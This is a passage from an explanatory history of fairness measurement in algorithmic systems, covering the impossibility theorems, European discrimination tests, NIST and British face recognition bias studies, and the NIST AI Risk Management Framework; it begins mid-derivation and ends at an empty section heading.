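The first equation gives $v = 1-u$, and the second gives $v = (1-u)/3$. Both can hold only if $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0, meaning everyone with the property scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which is fair in all three senses but doesn't help distinguish people who have the property from those who don't.

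The theorem applies to risk scores regardless of how someone arrives at them, including a judge's intuitive estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues drew no conclusion about which condition to give up.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that psychologists studying educational and employment tests had shown by the mid-1970s, before the 1978 hiring guidelines, that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once. It also proves that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of the textbook's three families of definitions at every possible cutoff.

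Their main theorem holds even when base rates are equal. A typical fairness test compares the average of some quantity in two groups. Two groups can have the same average but different spreads, and if a second test compares the spreads, the groups can still differ in some other way. However long the checklist, two groups can pass every test on it and still differ in a way that a further test would detect. A list of measures therefore cannot certify a system as simply "fair". But under the theorem, any difference in the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, and nobody would object to many of those differences. A standards body can reasonably test only for the differences that cause harm, if it can identify them.

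### Reply one: near enough may be possible

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few regulators demand. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves showed that a system can approximately meet their three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptional cases. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) also found that the impossibility weakens smoothly as the conditions are loosened. How close a system must be to an exceptional case is a practical question.

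Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that fairness measures are easier to satisfy together when some difference between groups is allowed. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted by computer the combinations that keep two groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values within a given tolerance. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 points, they found 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many wherever the base rates differed by less than 20 points, which they consider common in practice.

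They then tested whether any list of people in five real datasets could satisfy the three constraints if 30% of the people on it were wrong picks. In data on commuting times in New York, lists covering 5% to 55% of people could satisfy them across racial groups, although base rates differed by as much as 21 points. In data on a Ukrainian-language exam, no list of any length could satisfy them across the sexes, although the base rates, 4% and 11%, were only 7 points apart. A small gap between base rates doesn't guarantee a solution, because rates near zero leave less room for one than rates near 50%.

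This work shows that a suitable list exists, but a developer also needs a system that can produce one. The computer chose its lists using the known outcome of every case. A real system has to identify the same people beforehand, and may be unable to. COMPAS illustrates the difficulty, even though its base rates for Black and white defendants are only 12 points apart. If its figures for Black defendants stayed the same, and its predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants were each the full 5 points lower than for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would be about 36%. That is still 9 points below the 45% for Black defendants. To narrow the gap further, the courts would need a more accurate score or would have to label fewer people as higher risk.

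A weakness of tolerances set in percentage points is that labelling fewer people makes them easier to meet, because it lowers every group's false positive rate. False positive rates of 2% and 6% meet a 5-point tolerance, but innocent people in the second group are three times as likely to be wrongly labelled.

### Reply two: the measures answer different questions

The conflict may matter less if the measures share a common basis. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) presents demographic parity, equalised odds, equal accuracy and equal predictive values as special cases of an older idea, equality of opportunity. In the textbook's terms, they differ in who they treat as having an equal claim to a favourable decision. Demographic parity gives every group the same claim, while equalised odds gives the same claim to people who turn out to be alike in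 the property being predicted.

Different measures of COMPAS's fairness matter to different people. A judge wants to know what a high score means, and would have a reason to treat Black and white defendants differently if it meant different things for the two groups. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk. Chouldechova calculates how these wrong labels affect sentences under a simple rule that gives everyone labelled high risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months, Black defendants in Broward County who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

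The choice of fairness measure also depends on how the scores are used. Some probation services use risk scores to offer people help. A false positive then brings a benefit, so it is natural to compare false negative rates between groups. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify in predicting crime.

This reply helps where one question clearly matters most. It helps less with pre-trial release, where the judge and the defendant both have good reasons for their question and no score can satisfy both. Someone must still decide whose question matters more, and the dispute over whether a standards body should make that decision comes later in this history.

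### Reply three: the base rates may be the problem

Both theorems take the base rates as given. One objection from critics is that a base rate may be accurate but result from injustice. If one group went to worse schools, for example, fewer of its members may be able to do a job today. A tool that faithfully reproduces this disadvantage would satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity but fail demographic parity, which is why people who want to correct past wrongs often prefer demographic parity.

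The other objection is that inaccurate records may make the base rate wrong. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. ProPublica cites a 2013 study in which Canadian researchers suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

The hiring example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose 100 people in group B would do the job well, as in group A, but biased supervisors would give good ratings to only 50 of them. An auditor who relied on the ratings would record a base rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 20%, as in the original tables. The tool picked 40 people with good ratings and 10 without. If those 10 were typical of the people without good ratings, about three of them were good workers. The tool therefore found about 43 of the 100 good workers in group B and missed 57, so its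 true false negative rate was 57%, nearly three times the rate for group A. The auditor could not have calculated this from the ratings.

*Classification* concedes that equalising error rates does no good if the records reflect injustice, and that if people cannot agree on an adequate outcome to predict, it may be right not to use machine learning at all. The objection therefore applies well beyond fairness measures. It does not show that every difference in base rates is an artefact, and the auditor would need outside evidence, such as work samples marked without names, to tell which differences are real.

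*Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, treats this as a question of validity, using methods from the social sciences. Researchers cannot directly observe qualities such as "risk" or "being a good employee", so they measure substitutes such as arrests or ratings. Many disputes about fairness are actually about these substitutes. The construct studies in the 1978 guidelines addressed the same problem.

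Measuring even a simple outcome such as reoffending involves many choices. ProPublica did not count traffic offences, and it matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. It found matching errors in just under 4% of a sample of 400 cases. A standard would have to specify such choices as well as the fairness formula.

### Why European law has no fixed test

New York City took its fairness measure from discrimination law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found no measure that a standards body could take from the case law of the European Court of Justice and national courts. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and which evidence to admit. The Court tends to describe unlawful disparities in phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more", without a number. In *Jyske Finans*, it refused to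 treat a person's country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin, so an auditor who had compared customers by birthplace would have been measuring the wrong groups. Wachter and colleagues call this case-by-case approach contextual equality and regard its flexibility as deliberate and valuable.

The two statistical tests that European judges have used require only the decisions and each person's group. Let $R$ be the protected group's share of the people rejected and $P$ its share of the people accepted.

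| Test | Sign of possible discrimination | The hiring tool, for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | $R > P$ | 60% > 33% |
| Negative dominance | $R > 50\% > P$ | 60% > 50% > 33% |

The hiring tool fails both tests. The tests agree when the protected group makes up half the population, as in the early cases about women, but negative dominance works badly for minorities. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 Black employees. The decision would pass negative dominance if it also harmed 10 white employees, because Black employees would no longer be a majority of those harmed. It would pass demographic disparity only if it harmed all 100 white employees. A refusal to hire men with beards would exclude almost every practising Sikh man in Britain, but it would pass negative dominance because Sikhs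 would be only about 2% of the men excluded. A company could also pass negative dominance by splitting women into many ethnic groups, none of which forms a majority.

Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend demographic disparity, in a conditional form. Conditional demographic disparity compares $R$ and $P$ among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose that the hiring tool's 400 applicants had applied for two different jobs:

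| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Job 1: applicants | 160 | 60 |
| Job 1: picked | 96 (60%) | 36 (60%) |
| Job 2: applicants | 40 | 140 |
| Job 2: picked | 4 (10%) | 14 (10%) |
| Both jobs: picked | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The overall impact ratio is still 0.5, but within each job the tool picks both groups at the same rate. Whether that clears the employer depends on why so many people from group B applied for the second job. If recruiters had steered them towards it, comparing people within each job would hide the discrimination. *Classification* similarly warns that comparing only people with equal schooling can hide discrimination by an employer who demands more schooling than a job needs.

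For this reason, Wachter and colleagues want developers to produce the statistics routinely and judges to interpret them. They fear that developers who choose their own measure will choose the one that makes them look best. Much like Local Law 144, their proposal would fix what is measured without setting a pass mark, though a court would ultimately interpret the results. It would be of limited use to a developer who wants to know before launch whether a system is lawful.

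Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, found no quantifiable fairness measure in the Act. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for Europe's national equality bodies, expects harmonised standards to determine what statistical evidence developers must keep, and therefore what evidence equality bodies will find when they investigate.

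### Missing data and small groups

All the group measures require data on who belongs to which group. ProPublica could use the race that the sheriff's office had recorded. Many employers and lenders hold no such records, especially on religion, disability or sexual orientation, and European data protection law restricts collecting data on several of these traits.

Leaving the trait out of the system does not solve the problem. A program can predict a person's sex quite accurately from many weak clues, such as the websites they visit, and a program trained on biased decisions will use those clues if they improve its predictions. A developer who does not collect the trait then cannot see the effect.

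Auditors sometimes guess the trait instead, for example from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups and make them look more alike. If an auditor of the hiring tool put 20% of each group in the other one, and the mistakes were unrelated to the tool's decisions, the measured selection rates would be 45% and 30% instead of 50% and 25%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 without any change in the tool. A standard that permits guessing needs to specify how accurate the guesses must be.

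Combining traits makes fairness measures conflict more and error rates harder to estimate. Bell and colleagues show that when groups combine race and sex, the largest difference in base rates is at least as great as for either trait alone, and usually greater, so fewer systems can meet several measures at once. Each group also contains fewer people. To estimate a false negative rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points either way, an auditor needs about 250 people who truly have the property being predicted. At a base rate of 25%, that means nearly 1,000 applicants. The 14 combinations of sex and race in a New York audit would require about 14,000, and the smallest group may take years to reach the number it needs. Auditors can pool several employers' data, but the result describes the tool's average behaviour and may be wrong for any one employer.

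### When the output is free text

The group fairness measures all start from a decision or a score. A language model that drafts a reference letter or gives career advice produces neither, and there is usually no correct answer to compare with its text. If an employer uses the model to choose applicants, an auditor can use these measures, for instance by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing selection rates. Otherwise the auditor has to pick a feature of the text, such as how often a letter praises ability and how often it praises kindness, and find a way to score it. Because the model's wording varies between runs, the auditor must also run each prompt many times and compare averages. If a second model does the scoring, its biases affect the result.

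Sometimes a model should treat groups differently. Men and women, for example, need different advice on cancer screening. Anyone designing a fairness test for free text must therefore first decide which differences are appropriate, which resembles the search for the similarity metric $d$ in individual fairness.

Developers often rely on bias benchmarks, which are fixed sets of short prompts. In a typical benchmark, a model completes sentences about a nurse or an engineer, and the score reflects how often it assumes the person is a woman or a man. In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Kristian Lum and colleagues tested whether such benchmarks predict what models do in longer, more realistic tasks. They adapted three standard measures of gender and occupation bias, and applied comparable measures to bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The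 standard results had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. Choosing the least biased model by the short tests was no better than chance at finding the least biased model in realistic use.

The study covers only one kind of stereotype, so other benchmarks may do better, but their publishers would have to show that they do. In hiring, criterion-related studies are used to test whether scores on a selection test correlate with job performance. Before setting a pass mark for a bias benchmark, a standards body could ask for similar evidence that benchmark scores correlate with the model's behaviour in realistic tasks.

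## Face recognition: measuring error rates across groups since 2019

Face recognition software judges whether photographs of faces show the same person. Testers can check those judgments because governments hold millions of photographs of people whose identity they have established. Governments usually also know each person's age, sex, and race or country of birth, so a laboratory can run many developers' programs on the same photographs and count the mistakes for each group. This is why measurement has gone further for face recognition than for criminal justice or for hiring, where nobody can be sure which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

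### Two errors and one threshold

The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that do not. These are false positive and false negative rates, so comparing both across groups tests for equalised odds.

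Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Suppose a phone that unlocks at a similarity score of 0.80 admits one stranger in 10,000 and locks out its owner once in 100 attempts. At 0.85, it might admit only one stranger in 100,000 but lock out its owner three times in 100. Most operators use the same threshold for everyone, so if the software tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, the first group will have more false matches.

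The harm from an error depends on how the system is used. Unlocking a phone takes a one-to-one comparison, and if it fails, the owner can try again. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database, and a false match could lead officers to an innocent person.

### What NIST found in 2019

NIST had published error rates by group for one-to-one programs since 2017. Its much larger study of December 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280), also covered database searches. In that report, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) give public claims of bias, including a Georgetown University report on policing, as their motivation and mention no government order. They also point out that two studies often cited as evidence of bias in face recognition had tested programs that guess a person's sex.

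The study ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race, so for the rest NIST used country of birth instead and limited its analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

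False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rate.

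False non-matches depended more on photograph quality. Black people had the lowest rate in the mugshots, which police take under standard conditions. In the poorer border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Grother and colleagues caution that the mugshot result may reflect how much time had passed between photographs, since ageing makes people harder to match.

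The algorithms also varied greatly. Several from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, although the study did not investigate causes. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), a repost of NIST's announcement, reports that searches of an FBI mugshot database produced more false positives for Black women, but not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Some developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives across groups. Large disparities are therefore avoidable, and a buyer needs results for the specific algorithm it intends to use.

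The results also depend on how testers choose the pairs. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false positives as pairing strangers at random. A vendor could make the same program look far better by testing it on random pairs. Many academic studies also hid differences by comparing false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate instead of at the fixed threshold that operators use.

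### From raw differences to a standard method

NIST's charts for the 2019 study filled more than 1,200 pages, too many for most buyers to use. In 2022 NIST published a report on how to summarise differences between groups, and it now applies draft summary measures in its continuing tests. *FRTE Demographics*, the results page of NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, divides people into 50 groups using two sexes, five age groups and five regions of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that comparing pairs of strangers from the same group gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then reports the highest and lowest group rates and several measures of how far apart the groups' rates are.

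One measure divides the worst group's error rate by the best group's, and another divides it by the average. For the average, NIST uses both the ordinary mean and the geometric mean, which for four groups is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together. These measures can rank two systems differently.

| False matches per 100,000 comparisons | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 |
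| Group 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst group ÷ best group | 10 | 5 |
| Geometric mean of the four rates | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Worst group ÷ geometric mean | 1.8 | 3.3 |

System B looks fairer when we compare the worst group with the best, but System A looks fairer when we compare the worst group with the average. The comparisons disagree because System A makes unusually few false matches for one group, while System B makes unusually many for one group. But groups 2 and 3 are much better off with System B, and group 4 is no worse off. Ratios can also improve when no group benefits. If System A made five false matches per 100,000 for group 1 instead of one, its two ratios would improve to 2 and 1.2. A buyer therefore needs to see the false match rates as well as the ratios.

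In October 2024, ISO and IEC published a standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, as Part 10 of *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*. For two groups, the tester can report a difference or a ratio. For example, false match rates of 1% and 3% differ by 2 percentage points or by a factor of 3. For more than two groups, the tester can divide the largest rate by the geometric mean of the groups' rates, as in the table, or use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. NIST also reports both of these measures.

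The standard also covers how to plan and report a test. Testers must state in advance which groups and error rates matter, how large a difference would be of interest, and how many people the test needs. They should not infer a person's group from the photograph, because anything that distorts the face could then affect both the grouping and the match.

ISO/IEC 19795-10 sets no pass mark. Regulators and buyers decide how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable, so a test can follow the standard and still report a hundredfold difference. In 2019, Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any biometric application. The standard makes such a limit easier to write, because a regulator can now refer to an agreed calculation. A revision of the standard began in January 2025, less than four months after it was published, according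 to DIN's *Information technology*, a project notice from Germany's standards body.

NIST's ongoing results mostly concern one-to-one comparisons, but differences between groups can grow when a photograph is searched against many others. At three false matches per 100,000 comparisons, searching 10,000 photographs of strangers has about a 26% chance of producing at least one false match. For a group with ten times that false match rate, the chance is about 95%. This calculation treats a search as 10,000 separate comparisons. NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently, so testers have to measure their error rates directly.

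### What the British tests found

British police use face recognition in three ways. Retrospective searches compare a photograph from an investigation with a database, live systems scan people passing a camera, and operator-initiated checks let an officer use a phone to photograph someone. All forces have access to retrospective searches, and 13 of the 43 in England and Wales were using live systems by March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

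The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tests these systems for the authorities. It first evaluated NEC software for the Metropolitan and South Wales police (NPL, 2023). *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary, reports no difference between groups in retrospective searches or operator-initiated checks. In live use, the differences were not statistically significant at some settings.

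The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database produced a much less favourable result. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec software that police forces use to search custody photographs. The laboratory reused the images from its NEC evaluation, with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and about 180,000 police custody images. Some searches were for volunteers whose photographs were in the test database, and others were for volunteers whose photographs were not. In the second group, anyone the software returned was a false positive.

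| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches that returned a wrong person, all volunteers | Black women | White women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a wrong person about 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.70, the ratio was only about 5, but the difference between the two rates rose from 10 percentage points to 57. A regulator who limited only the ratio would therefore prefer the lower threshold, even though it produces far more false positives for both groups. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise, because the rate for white women is based on very few errors. The observed rate for white men was zero, so the ratio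 of the worst group's rate to the best group's is undefined.

Finding the problem required breaking down the results by sex and ethnicity together. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

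### What the authorities did about the results

British public bodies have a broad legal duty, the Public Sector Equality Duty, to have due regard to equality. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the test so that police forces could assure themselves they were meeting this duty, as the minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). The duty does not specify an error rate, so the police still had to choose a threshold.

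Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%. At the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with potential matches to 3,500.

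This drop is much larger than the loss of correct matches in the laboratory, where even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced successful searches from 99.8% to 91.9%. Many of the lost results may have been false positives. Others may have been correct matches from poor images, which tend to score lower than the volunteers' clear photographs. The published figures do not show how many were of each kind, so it is unclear whether the police lost useful leads or mostly bad ones.

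The public learned of the results in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not state the threshold in use, but reported that at the police setting the software finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the version dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had since released several updates and improved its results in NIST's tests.

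The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before it responded. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Two commissioners speaking for the APCC, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

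The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. The department planned operational trials for early 2026, but police inspectors still reported bias in retrospective searches that November.

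### How close the live tests come to a pass mark

The College of Policing, which sets professional guidance, suggests that in most live deployments, fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by who are not on the watchlist should trigger an alert. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) turns this guidance into a fairness test. A system fails if false alert rates differ between groups by a statistically significant amount and the worst group's rate exceeds one in 1,000.

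Whether a system passes depends on the threshold and on the size of the watchlist, so the same software can pass in one deployment and fail in another. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the expected false alert rate was one in 1,900 overall but about one in 375 for Black women, so the system failed. With 1,800 faces and the same threshold, the expected rate for Black women fell to about one in 3,700, and the system passed. A developer cannot meet a limit on the worst group's rate by making more mistakes about everyone else, as it could with a limit on the ratio between groups.

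The statistical condition is less convincing. The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences were not significant, but there were only seven false alerts, which the laboratory acknowledges were too few to reveal a difference. The reported rates imply that five of the seven involved one Black woman. For Black women as a group, the expected rate with 18,000 faces was about one in 1,200, but the standard error was as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. A smaller test would make significant differences even harder to find, so a system could pass more easily.

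### What these tests leave out

NIST used no surveillance video or internet photographs in 2019, and the British volunteers' photographs were mostly clear. Police often have worse images. In November 2026, inspectors found that some users had submitted blurred images or images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The database photographs can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of Scottish custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for facial recognition.

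The tests also don't cover human review of the results. Police rules require a trained operator and an investigator to check each potential match and look for other evidence, which could catch many of the software's mistakes. But the inspectors found investigators who did not know that a match was only a lead, and a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, according to the police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a false match.

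Review matters most when a system uses no threshold and always returns, say, the 50 closest faces. Grother and colleagues consider differences in the algorithm's false positive rate unimportant in that case, because every search for someone outside the database returns innocent people. But in the British results, with equal numbers of searches for each group and no threshold, Black women made up 20% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 13%. Each would have made up about 17% if the software had treated the groups alike.

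Who appears in those results also depends on whom the police search for. When the laboratory adjusted its figures to match the demographics of people arrested, white men's share of the wrong candidates rose from 13% to 47%, with no change in the software. It concluded that the choice of searches can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm. Even with equal error rates, the burden would be unequal if police searched for one group more often or held more of its members' photographs.

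An error rate also cannot show whether scanning a crowd is justified. On one day of the laboratory's filming in London, about 24,000 people walked past the cameras in seven hours. At one false alert per 1,000 people, the system would wrongly flag about 24 of them and scan everyone else's face too. Whether a search for wanted people justifies this depends on the seriousness of the crimes, the alternatives and the public's right to privacy. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog on 4 November 2026. Three weeks later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology and listed possible bias in face recognition among its concerns (*New inquiry*, 2026).

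## The United States directs NIST to manage AI risk, 2019 to 2024

NIST cited public claims of bias, rather than a government order, as the reason for its 2019 study of face recognition. That year, the White House began instructing the agency on AI in general, and Congress followed in 2020. The main result was a voluntary framework that includes fairness as a goal but leaves users to decide how to measure it and what result is acceptable.

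### From an executive order to a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, on 11 February 2019. One of its aims, which NIST quotes, was for technical standards to reflect federal priorities for "innovation, public trust, and public confidence" in AI systems. The order gave NIST the narrower task of writing a plan for federal engagement in developing standards and tools for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems (NIST, 2019).

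NIST finished the plan in August 2019. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the plan recommended a long-term federal commitment to standards work, better coordination and expertise among agencies, and research into how to include aspects of trustworthiness in standards. The order therefore prepared the government to help write standards, but did not itself lead to a test.

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, Congress gave NIST two years to work with other organisations on a voluntary risk management framework (U.S. Code). The framework had to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias, and methods for assessing whether a system was trustworthy.

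The Act also directed NIST to support the development of standards and guidelines "by which to test for bias" in training data and applications. No other directive of this period came as close to ordering a fairness test. But NIST could "support" such standards without finishing one, and Congress did not ask for a pass mark. "Measures of fairness" appear only in a list of work that NIST's director "may" support. Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's work under the Act in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025.

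### How NIST wrote the framework

The work took 18 months, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. NIST issued a formal request for information, then published a concept paper and two drafts for public comment. It also held three workshops and many smaller meetings, according to its *Executive Summary* of the framework. Companies and campaigners could argue for changes, but NIST decided on the final wording itself, without the kind of ballot that ISO or CEN holds.

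The first draft put bias in a single item with accuracy, privacy and several other criteria, which "are measured, qualitatively or quantitatively", as quoted in comments by BSA, a trade association for software companies. The final version gives fairness and bias their own item, but says they are "evaluated" instead of "measured". A developer could also have met the draft wording with a written description and no figures, so the new verb was a smaller concession than it may seem.

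### Three kinds of bias

In 2022, while drafting the framework, NIST published its report on bias, Special Publication 1270, which divides bias into three categories. All three could affect the hiring tool described earlier.

Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions and society. If an employer has long recruited from a few universities that admitted few people from group B, its records will favour group A even if every recruiter was impartial. Statistical and computational bias comes from errors in data or calculation, often because a sample is unrepresentative. A tool that learned mostly from group A's applications may judge group B's less accurately. Human bias comes from how people make decisions and interpret information. For example, a recruiter might trust a high score too readily or assume the worst when part of an application is missing.

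NIST stresses that each kind of bias can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. The division matters for testing because a gap in selection rates could come from any of the three, and the remedies differ. Collecting more applications from group B might correct a sampling error, but it would not stop a recruiter from misreading the scores. NIST meant the report as a first step and promised that its later work would include "formal guidance and standards".

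### What the framework contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) appeared in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system:

- does its intended job correctly and consistently, which NIST calls being valid and reliable
- does not endanger people, property or the environment
- withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events
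- comes with information about how it works and people who answer for it
- lets users understand how it reaches its results and what they mean
- protects privacy
- treats people fairly, with harmful bias under control

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. It gives no general rule for trading off the other characteristics of trustworthiness, although they can conflict. For instance, when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects decisions about fairness. NIST advises organisations to settle such conflicts openly and to justify the result.

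The practical part of the framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation writes its policies, assigns responsibilities and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, it records what a system is for, whom it might harm and how much risk the organisation will tolerate, then makes a first decision about whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it chooses methods and tests the system. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and what to do about them. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, most of which describe a desired outcome. It says they are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them.

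One passage comes close to setting a threshold that systems must meet. NIST says that if a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage those risks. But the organisation assesses its own risks, so in practice the advice applies only if it has already judged them unacceptable.

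*Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, strongly supports that principle. However, it objects that companies are free to ignore the framework and that NIST does not specify an acceptable level of risk in any domain. It concludes that the framework should not replace binding regulation. These objections describe the framework's limits fairly, though the first should be directed at Congress, which had asked for a voluntary framework.

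### Following fairness through the framework

The table traces the fairness goal from the list of characteristics to NIST's most detailed advice, which is in an online companion called the Playbook.

| Level | What NIST provides | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | "Fair – with harmful bias managed" | What fairness means for this system |
| Measure function | Advice to choose suitable methods and start with the most significant risks | Which risks to measure |
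| Subcategory Measure 2.11 | The outcome that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented" | How to evaluate them |
| Playbook | Steps for an assessment and examples of fairness measures | The measure, the groups, the sample size and the acceptable difference |

*Measure*, part of NIST's Playbook, suggests starting with the type of harm. A system may deny people jobs or loans, work less well for some of them, or stereotype them. The organisation then identifies the groups at risk, including overlapping ones, and quantifies the harm. It can use a general fairness measure "if appropriate", along with measures designed for the setting in collaboration with the people affected. Experts in the field should investigate the causes of any substantial differences between groups.

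NIST's examples of general measures include demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. The hiring tool misses 20% of good applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, which requires only equal false negative rates. It fails demographic parity and equalised odds.

An employer who chose equal opportunity could report that the tool treated both groups alike, while one who chose demographic parity would report a large disparity, and both would have followed the Playbook. NIST knew about this problem, since its reading list for Measure 2.11 includes Chouldechova's paper on why fairness measures conflict. NIST also advises organisations to document how they chose their measures and which ones they rejected. That would help an auditor spot a measure chosen because it makes the tool look fair, if the organisation follows the advice and shows the auditor the record.

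NIST tells users to "define acceptable levels of difference" in line with their own policies, business requirements, the law and ethical standards. Where the law sets no number, the organisation has to choose one. The hiring tool's selection rates are 25 percentage points apart, so an employer that set a limit of 30 points could call the gap acceptable. Critics might well find that limit unreasonable, but the framework does not provide for an outside body to reject it.

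The Playbook also suggests remedies, such as changing the training data, the training process or the system's results, but even these depend on the setting. Since 1991, for example, Title VII has forbidden American employers to adjust the scores of employment tests by race or sex, so an employer could not close a gap that way.

### Why NIST set no required measure or pass mark

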